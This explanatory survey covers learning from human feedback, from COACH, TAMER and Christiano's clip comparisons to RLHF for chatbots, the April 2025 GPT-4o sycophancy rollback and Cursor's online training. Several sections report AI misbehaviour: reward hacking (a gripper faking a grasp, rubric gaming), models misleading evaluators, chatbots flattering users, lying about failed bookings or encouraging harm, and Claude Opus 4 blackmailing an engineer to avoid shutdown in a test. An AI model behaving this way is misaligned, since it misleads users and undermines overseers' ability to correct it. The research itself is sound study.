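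MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values. They used artificial feedback in a small grid with a row of cells to avoid, and ran each combination 99 times.

| Artificial feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 in forbidden cells | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Did poorly unless feedback could reach earlier steps |
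| Approval for each correct action, as well as the task reward | Did poorly because it collected praise in loops | Did best | Did slightly worse than TAMER |
| Advantage over the agent's current policy | Still failed in 14% of runs after 100 attempts | Never improved in 29% of runs | Did best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. The comparison used a simplified version of TAMER that added up feedback instead of learning to predict it, so we can infer little about the full method from the exact failure rate.

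### Late presses and long histories

COACH deals with late presses in two ways. First, it applies each press to the action taken d steps earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues set d to 6 steps of 33 milliseconds, or about 0.2 seconds, which is at the short end of the usual range of human delays.

Second, it keeps an eligibility trace, e, a running total of the changes that would have made recent actions more likely. At each step, the program shrinks the old total by a factor λ and adds the newest change:

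e ← λe + ∇log π(a | s)

θ ← θ + α f e

One press therefore affects a series of actions, and affects recent ones most. With λ = 0.95, an action counts about a fifth as much as one taken a second later. With λ = 0.9999, an action counts 83% as much as one taken a minute later.

COACH can keep several traces at once. In the robot study, presses of +1 and −1 used the short trace and a press of +4 used the long one, so the trainer could give feedback on what the robot had just done or reward everything it had done in the past few minutes.

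### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled machine with a camera. It could drive forward or backward, turn either way or stay still. The trainer gave feedback with a Nintendo Wii controller and taught it five behaviours using a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top:

- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near;
- backing away from the ball when it was near and turning away when it was far;
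- following the ball;
- going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder;
- driving to the cylinder.

COACH learned each behaviour in less than two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking the result. TAMER learned the first three but failed on the last two, which the trainer taught in stages.

To teach the robot to alternate between the ball and the cylinder, the trainer rewarded it for approaching the ball and then turning away when close, then did the same with the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot trained with COACH combined the two behaviours. The robot trained with TAMER forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and it drifted off course.

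For the last task, the trainer borrowed lure training from animal trainers. The robot first learned to follow the ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder and pressed +4 once. Afterwards, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER could not learn from this press because it credited only actions from the previous 0.2 to 0.8 seconds.

One of the paper's authors trained the robot, deliberately giving larger rewards for larger improvements and gradually reducing praise. The results are qualitative, so they show that COACH can work on a physical robot but not how often it would work for an ordinary user.

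### When a small reward makes TAMER unlearn

MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that TAMER forgot because it treats each press as a target to predict. To demonstrate this, they built a scenario in which the robot had to stay still whenever the ball was in view and drive forward when only the cylinder was in view.

The trainer first taught the robot to stay by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, and the program added these presses into one large signal. The trainer then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects appeared together, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it with a single press, and the robot drove forward.

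Suppose, for example, that with both objects in view, TAMER predicts approval of 4 for staying and 3 for driving forward. The robot stays and gets +1, which is 3 less than predicted. If the update corrects half the error, the prediction for staying drops to 2.5, below the prediction for driving forward. The reward has weakened the behaviour it was meant to strengthen because it was smaller than earlier ones.

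A trainer who praises the robot less as it improves will produce this pattern. COACH avoids the problem because any positive button press for staying makes the robot more likely to stay.

### Deep COACH: learning from Minecraft images

The TurtleBot's policy was a simple linear function of hand-made image features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced it with a neural network that learned from images in the video game Minecraft. As in Deep TAMER, the researchers first trained the image-compressing part of the network without human feedback.

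Their program, Deep COACH, also reuses old presses, storing each one with up to ten of the steps that led to it. When it learns from a stored step, it multiplies the update by the action's probability under the current policy, divided by its probability when the agent took it. This corrects for changes in how often the agent takes the action, but not for changes in what the press meant. In the three-action example, a stored +1 for the middle action would still encourage it after the agent had learned the best action, even though a new press would then be −1.

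Two of the researchers trained the agent to walk to a gold block in a room and to patrol the room's edge clockwise. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback presses. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach the block reliably, while the original COACH sometimes got stuck repeating one action. On patrol, Deep COACH circled the room with occasional lapses, most of which it soon corrected. Deep TAMER stopped often and sometimes lost the behaviour permanently.

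Feedback to Deep COACH was mostly negative at first and became rarer as the agent improved. This fits the idea of policy-dependent feedback, but the trainers already knew the theory. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with ordinary users to later work.

### Policy Shaping: approval as evidence

A press of "good" can also be a clue to which action the trainer considers best. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, built an algorithm called Advise on this idea. It assumes that the trainer knows the best action in each state, but that each "right" or "wrong" label is correct only with probability C, called the consistency. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action, the probability that the action is optimal is

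P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With a consistency of 0.8 and two net approvals, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. With no net approval it is 0.5, so the labels give no information. With two net disapprovals it is about 0.06.

If a state has only one optimal action, evidence for one action is also evidence against the others. Advise accounts for this, then multiplies the resulting probabilities by those the agent has learned from the task's own reward. Suppose the robot estimates from experience that smoothing has a 30% chance of being better than folding at once, and smoothing has two net approvals. The labels favour smoothing by 16 to 1, so the combined probability is (0.3 × 16) / (0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 1), or about 87%. As the robot gains experience, its own estimate can outweigh a few mistaken labels.

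Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated teacher whose reliability they could control. Advise learned fastest when the teacher labelled every action correctly. When labels were scarce or often wrong, it still did about as well as or better than an agent without feedback, while methods that converted labels into rewards sometimes did much worse. But Advise needs an estimate of C. If the estimate is close to 0.5, the labels have almost no effect, and if it is too high, the agent may follow bad advice.

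The dog experiment is a problem for this approach too. If a trainer approves a middling action twice because it improves on a bad habit, Advise estimates a 94% chance that the action is optimal. Two later disapprovals only return the estimate to 50%. Advise treats the contradiction as random error, although the trainer may have been right each time about whether the action was an improvement.

### Advantage or regret?

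Some recent research measures regret, which is how far behaviour falls short of the best the agent could have done, instead of comparing behaviour with the agent's usual standard. In the three-action example, the middle action always has a regret of 1, however the agent usually behaves. Regret could explain why people punished the dog that was always alright, but not why they praised the same step from a dog that had behaved badly before.

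Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied whether researchers can influence the standard people use to choose between pairs of recorded clips. Showing people each clip's total reward or regret, or training them to use one of these measures, brought their choices close to the measure the researchers wanted. Rewording the question helped only in some settings. In a follow-up, people trained on one task did not apply the measure consistently to a new one, possibly because of fatigue.

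Instructions can also change what button presses mean. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes an experiment in which researchers told trainers that the agent would take silence as either approval or disapproval. To learn well, the agent had to interpret silence the same way. The survey also reports that some trainers mainly reward correct actions while others mainly punish mistakes. COACH always treats silence as zero, so it misses what such trainers mean when they do nothing.

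In robotics, *ARM* (2026) asks people to mark whether a robot is making progress (+1), standing still (0) or going backwards (−1). It calls these labels "relative advantage", but they compare two moments in the same attempt, so they do not depend on how the robot usually behaves.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) combines the two standards. Its method, RePO, assumes that people compare a partly finished answer with the best possible one and also consider how the model that wrote it is likely to continue. Training language models on this assumption improved their results on mathematical reasoning and human-preference benchmarks, but this is only indirect evidence that people judge this way.

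## Learning from comparisons of video clips

COACH learns only while a trainer gives feedback, which is enough for skills that take a few minutes to teach. An agent learning an Atari game from scratch may need hundreds of hours of play, far more than anyone would watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour and used their judgements to train a reward model that scored the rest. OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method together.

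### A loop of three processes

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts. The reward model gives every step a predicted reward, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to earn more of it.
2. The program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
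3. The program refits the reward model to the person's choices, and the agent trains on the updated rewards.

These processes run asynchronously, so slow answers do not hold up the agent. In the Atari experiments, the agent trained for 50 million time steps, or about 930 hours of play at normal speed. People compared 5,500 pairs of clips for each game, which add up to about five hours of footage, or 0.55% of the agent's play.

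Contractors made most of the comparisons. They were told to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so their choices should reflect the rewards within the clip. The algorithm works out the long-term consequences, which in TAMER the trainer has to judge. As in Pref-GUIDE, comparisons also reduce the effect of a person's shifting standards.

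### From choices to rewards

To learn from a choice, the program needs a formula that links rewards to preferences. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over the steps of each clip, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P₁ = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If two clips have predicted rewards of 3 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 0.88. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly gives the odds that one beats the other.

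The training loss measures how badly the prediction fits the answer:

loss = −(μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂),

where μ₁ and μ₂ record the person's answer. In the example, the possible answers have these effects:

| Answer | μ₁ | μ₂ | Loss | Push on the gap R₁ − R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 is better | 1 | 0 | 0.13 | Widens it, with strength 0.12 |
| Clip 2 is better | 0 | 1 | 2.13 | Narrows it, with strength 0.88 |
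| Tie | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.13 | Narrows it, with strength 0.38 |
| Can't tell | – | – | – | None, because the program discards the pair |

When a person chooses between two clips, the slope of the loss determines how much that choice changes the reward model. The change is larger when the model had given that choice a lower probability.

This could give careless mistakes too much influence. If the gap were 10, choosing the wrong clip by accident would produce a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This assumption lowers the prediction in the example from 0.88 to 0.84 and limits the loss from any one choice to about 3.

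Each choice applies to a whole clip, which lasts 25 steps in the Atari games, so the reward model has to learn from many comparisons which steps affected the choices.

The predicted choices depend only on differences in reward between clips, so adding the same amount to every step's reward leaves them unchanged. The program therefore rescales the rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread. But such a shift can change behaviour in a task the agent can end early, because a positive reward for every step gives it a reason to put off finishing. Christiano and colleagues removed these endings from their tasks for a different reason. If an attempt stops whenever the robot falls over, the agent can learn from the ending that falling is bad, and it is no longer learning from human feedback alone.

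### Choosing which clips to compare

Most pairs of clips would improve the reward model very little. To find useful pairs, the program trains three reward models, each on a different random sample of the choices so far. It then draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the three models' predictions differ most. It also averages the models' rescaled rewards to train the agent.

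Suppose the three models put the chance that a person prefers clip 1 at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The variance of these predictions is 0.11, so the program is likely to show the pair to a person. If all three predictions are 0.5, the variance is zero and the program skips the pair. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, but in the second the person may have no preference between the clips.

Christiano and colleagues tested the rule of choosing pairs by disagreement in ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time. A program generated synthetic labels by choosing the clip with the higher true reward. On some tasks, the rule led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. The researchers called their measure of uncertainty "a crude approximation".

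Later results are more favourable, although the benefit varies. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) adopted disagreement sampling because it had reliably produced the best policies in an earlier comparison of selection methods. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that disagreement sampling beat random choice on a simulated running robot, most clearly when training started with 50 labels. With 25, the models had probably been trained on too little data for their disagreements to be informative, and 100 were enough to train a good reward model with either method.

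*LEMUR* (2026) tested a related rule that picks the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain. The rule did only modestly better than random choice, and the amount of behaviour in each clip mattered much more. Christiano and colleagues had also found that longer clips were more informative, though less informative per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so the researchers chose the shortest length beyond which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

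### Why labels must keep coming during training

Another ablation used only labels collected at the beginning of training, and the results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies.

Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, attribute this to exploration. As the agent's behaviour changes, it reaches situations that nobody has judged, and the reward model has to extrapolate. The agent makes this distribution shift worse by learning to seek out situations whose reward the model overestimates. If people are still comparing clips, they can see the endless rallies and prefer a clip in which the agent wins a point.

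The program spreads the labels over training, with more at the start. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy. The labelling rate then fell gradually, to half its initial level after two million steps.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

In the main experiments, the researchers hid the true reward from the agent and used it only to measure performance. They also taught three behaviours for which the software had no reward.

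| Task | Human comparisons | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | About 35 to 60 minutes per task | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | About 5 hours per game | Ranged from failure to better than training on the game's score |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Less than an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
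| Running on one leg | 800 | Less than an hour | Learned the behaviour |
| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | About an hour | Stayed level for much of the time, but changes of background confused the agent |

The times for the robot tasks and the Atari games follow from the contractors' typical answering time of three to five seconds.

Human labels were sometimes as useful as synthetic ones and sometimes only half as useful. On one robot task they were better, because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright. That hint helped, so the improvement came partly from whoever wrote the instructions. One of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the eight robot tasks. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, while the other results average three or five runs.

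In Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it earns few points. People gave credit for getting closer to overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels did better than the same algorithm trained on the score. In Q*bert, the agent never learned to clear the first level from human labels, possibly because short clips of the game are hard to follow.

A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to describe in terms of joint angles and speeds. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an agent learned to do one in about 70 simulated hours of practice, while a person spent less than an hour comparing video clips. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same robot, based on how fast it rotated backwards and how high it was. This also produced a backflip, but a less elegant one. The researchers supplied the feedback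 and judged the elegance themselves, so this is an illustration rather than a controlled test.

At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36 in 2017, while the computing time to train an Atari agent cost $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that there was little to gain from reducing the number of labels further.

### The gripper that only appeared to grasp

A person can reward only what they see. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators could not judge depth from the flat image and preferred these clips. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

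This example, with invented numbers, shows why training can favour such behaviour. A real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. On camera, a real grasp looks the same as a gripper held in front of the object. The judge believes that 80% of clips that look like this show a real grasp, and so values each at 0.8.

| Behaviour | Chance that it looks like a grasp | Average value to the judge | True average value |
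|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to grasp the object | 60% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Holding the gripper in front of it | 100% | 0.8 | 0 |

The judge is fairly sceptical and answers consistently, but training still favours the useless behaviour because it looks successful every time. The robot need not intend to deceive. More comparisons from the same camera would only make the reward model more confident, whereas a second camera would reveal the problem.

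In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a general theory of judges who see only part of what happens, and distinguished two faults. In deceptive inflation, a policy looks better than a truly optimal one partly because the judge overestimates it more, as with the gripper. In overjustification, a policy performs worse than it could in order to stop the judge from underestimating it. A robot might do this by holding every object up to the camera before putting it away. Lang and colleagues proved that if training on a limited view produces a policy that is not truly optimal, it has at least one of these faults when compared with an optimal policy that the judge rates lower. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a view that always shows the same events in the same way.

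One possible remedy is to give the algorithm a model of what the judge can see and what the judge assumes about the rest. In four small simulations of an agent installing software, this led to the best policy three times, while the standard method never found it. But the researchers knew their artificial judge's beliefs exactly, and nobody knows a real person's beliefs that well. Even with that knowledge, an algorithm may be unable to distinguish two outcomes that look identical to the judge.

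### From video clips to chatbot answers

Developers of language models kept the same basic design. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its path from the 2017 experiments through models that summarise text and follow instructions to ChatGPT. Training usually has three steps:

1. A language model that has already learned from large amounts of text is trained on examples to follow instructions.
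2. People compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on their choices.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, but the reward model usually gives each answer one score instead of adding up rewards over the steps of a clip. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Companies can also use ordinary users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up.

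A judge of written answers can see every word and still miss an error, because checking takes time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They used a reward model trained on comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' replies. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer.

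After training, evaluators approved of the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its earlier answers and 70.2% of its later ones. The model had become better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with selective or invented evidence. Like the gripper, it had learned to appear successful to evaluators, even though it was trained with an ordinary reward model that nobody had designed to encourage deception.

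### When preferences do not fit one score

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each clip or answer has a single score, which strictly limits the choices it can represent. If people prefer fold A to fold B 88% of the time and fold B to fold C 88% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 98% of the time.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that real preferences can be circular, because people may attend to different qualities in different comparisons. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. The best-fitting scores are then equal, so the model predicts an even split for every pair, even though people clearly prefer one option in each.

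Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the assumption fails, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to people's actual choices, with more weight on the pairs that appear more often in the data. How developers select pairs therefore affects the scores as well as the speed of learning.

Comparisons can also hide disagreement between judges. If half the judges always prefer a neat fold and the other half always prefer a quick one, their votes between a neat, slow fold and a quick, untidy one split evenly, just as they would if no judge had a preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that choices between two options cannot reveal such a mixture of preferences, and that rankings of at least three options are needed.

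### Replacing the human judges

Collecting comparisons is still a bottleneck, according to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025). Many developers therefore still use a learned judge but ask people for fewer comparisons, or none.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a robotics reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, as well as videos of people. They generated the comparisons automatically, ranking a successful attempt above a failed one, a video of the requested task above a video of a different task, and a video played forwards above one that partly runs backwards. The last rule teaches the model to penalise a robot that undoes its own work. In tests on real robots, policies that used this reward model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative. Other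 systems get their comparisons from AI models that interpret images and text (*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, 2026), although some still ask people.

For language models, human comparisons are now one part of a longer training process. Lambert lists them alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs the model's code. Tasks without a definite answer often use a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model checks one by one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large Chinese language model, describes a system with no conventional reward model trained on human labels. Simple rules or tests score tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, the language model itself judges the answers, using rubrics and a small number of human annotations.

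Human comparisons can also fail to cover what a model later does. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, most of the alignment training for its Claude 4 models used feedback on chats in which the model used no tools. This worked for chatbots but not for agents. In a fictional test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic traced most of this behaviour to the original language model, which the feedback had failed to correct. It has since added more varied training situations and documents that explain the principles Claude should follow, and models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards have never blackmailed the engineer in this test.

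Automatic judges also miss some errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions and used another model to mark the answers against rubrics. They had three stronger models check the marks. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

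A better judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular points. Training made the answers more complete but also less accurate and less concise. When strong models compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred those the language model had written before training.

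## User ratings as rewards: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot users can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gives a company free judgements from the people it wants to satisfy. In April 2025, OpenAI used such ratings as an additional reward when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. This behaviour is called sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or good for them.

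### From release to rollback

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. According to the second, the company trains its models with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals affect how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, changed how memory was used, and included more recent training data. Neither account gives the new signal's weight.

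Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares their reactions. The small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

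The A/B test was a weak check on this change because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups could do well on those measures without giving better advice.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. The rollback to the previous version began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

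OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates. In its first account, the company had also said that it would revise its use of feedback to favour users' long-term satisfaction.

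### How a modest weight reverses a ranking

A user might ask for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. The model can point out the flaw or praise the plan. The main reward slightly favours pointing out the flaw, but users are much more likely to approve of praise. The total reward is the main reward plus the weighted approval score.

| Answer | Main reward | Approval score | Total with weight 0.05 | Total with weight 0.2 |
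|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.715 | 0.76 |
| Praises the plan | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The candid answer scores 0.05 higher than praise on the main reward but 0.5 lower on approval. Praise therefore earns the higher total reward once the weight on approval exceeds 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and training then makes praise more common.

If the main reward gives 0.9 to a correct answer and 0.2 to a false one, the same difference in approval would need a weight of 1.4 to reverse the ranking. A model's scores on factual tests could therefore stay the same while its responses to plans, worries and opinions change.

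Several small changes can also combine to favour praise over candour. If two new signals each favour praise by 0.5 and each have a weight of 0.06, each contributes 0.03. Neither is enough alone to overcome the candid answer's lead of 0.05, but their total of 0.06 is. This would fit OpenAI's "early assessment" that changes which looked beneficial individually may have tipped the balance when combined.

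### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI established that the update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, that its training included a new signal from user ratings, and that the checks before release missed the problem. OpenAI was less certain about the cause. In its first account, it attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, it said it believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

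Retraining the same model without the thumbs signal would show how much that signal mattered. Neither account reports such an ablation.

Meta came closer to one with its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that users can attach to it. They then trained three versions of a language model that differed only in the weight on this reward. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Unlike in the example above, the program did not add up all three rewards for every answer, because each reward had its own set of prompts. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

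| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

About one message in a thousand gets a Love reaction, so a 28% increase raises the rate to roughly 1.28 per thousand. The models became more cheerful, and their safety scores fell. They also said goodbye more often, because users tend to give Love reactions at the end of a conversation. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still typing.

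This experiment shows that changing the weight on user approval is enough to change a chatbot's manner and make it less helpful. However, Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and users may give a heart for different qualities than a thumbs-up.

### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how extreme the effects of training on user ratings can be. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and wrote programs to generate about 128,000 opening situations in which users talked about personal problems, tried to book tickets, asked whether to do something risky or raised political questions. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. In each round, the researchers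 trained the chatbot towards the highest-rated answers and away from the lowest-rated, then collected new conversations.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged violence or drug use when users wanted support for it, and played down the risks of actions they were considering. When a booking failed, the chatbot told users it had gone through, because they could not see the error and gave worse ratings when told about it.

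In another experiment on personal problems, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them such encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Checks on a random sample of conversations could easily miss this behaviour.

The remedies worked only partly:

- Williams and colleagues mixed in conventional safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training examples. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.
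- They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of their trips.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users, but not how common they are.

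### When the model cannot tell users apart

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) later tested what happens when nothing identifies the users who want validation. They trained a language model for emotional support, using a simulated user's final mood as the reward. They varied, from 0% to 50%, the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were to blame for a conflict. Other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault in half of the posts.

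The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. This share rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training, and did not rise when there were none.

A model that cannot tell users apart learns from their average reaction. If users who seek validation rate endorsement 0.5 higher than criticism and everyone else rates it 0.1 lower, endorsement has the higher average rating once more than a sixth of users seek validation. The model then learns to give endorsement to all users, including those who prefer criticism.

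Asking the model for honesty made little difference. Across the runs with the larger shares of validation-seekers, its endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they did not. The model could still distinguish between the two groups of posters, but it had become more likely to endorse both.

When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model behaved more like the one in the earlier experiment. It endorsed at least 96% of posters who sought validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was more critical of others than the original model was. Stating these goals therefore did not make its judgements more accurate. The results come from simulated users and mostly from one small model, so they do not show how large the effect would be in a commercial chatbot.

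### Does training on approval create sycophancy?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. In the idealised version of this training, the new probability of answer y to prompt x is proportional to

π₀(y | x) e^(βr(x, y)),

where π₀ is the policy before training, r is the learned reward and β is the strength of the training. With weak training, agreement grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.

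For instance, a model might agree with a false belief 20% of the time, and the reward might be 0.5 higher whenever it agrees. Agreement then rises to 29% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 4. A model that never agreed would not start, because this formula can only change the frequency of answers the model already gives.

Training before the preference stage may account for most sycophantic answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models, using three tests. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Earlier evidence was mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*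 (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy in models before preference training and another that could not reproduce this with OpenAI's models.

This is good evidence that human preferences don't cause all sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about the GPT-4o update, which made an existing chatbot worse. Yang and colleagues studied small models and fixed collections of comparisons, not ratings from live users.

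Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from answers that agree with the user to stop agreement from increasing. Zhang and colleagues tried other penalties for endorsement, and the results varied between training runs.

### Accepting and rejecting code

Live user signals have worked better in programming, where users soon find out whether a suggestion is useful. The code editor Cursor has an autocomplete feature called Tab, which handles more than 400 million requests a day. Programmers press the Tab key to accept a suggestion, and *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains the feature on whether they accept its suggestions.

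In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Without the penalty for rejection, it would do best by making a suggestion every time. The training is on-policy, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can collect data for the next update. The release and data collection together take one and a half to two hours.

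The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

Rejection is harder to define than acceptance. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer does not press Tab within 10 seconds or makes another edit. It would therefore count a good suggestion as rejected if the programmer took 11 seconds to read it.

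Acceptance can also be a poor measure of usefulness. GitHub, whose Copilot assistant also completes code, explains in *The road to better completions* that focusing on the acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code, and a new model raised this figure by 20%. An early version trained with reinforcement learning filled its suggestions with unnecessary comments, and GitHub had to add a penalty.

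By March 2026, Cursor was using live training on Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company could release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

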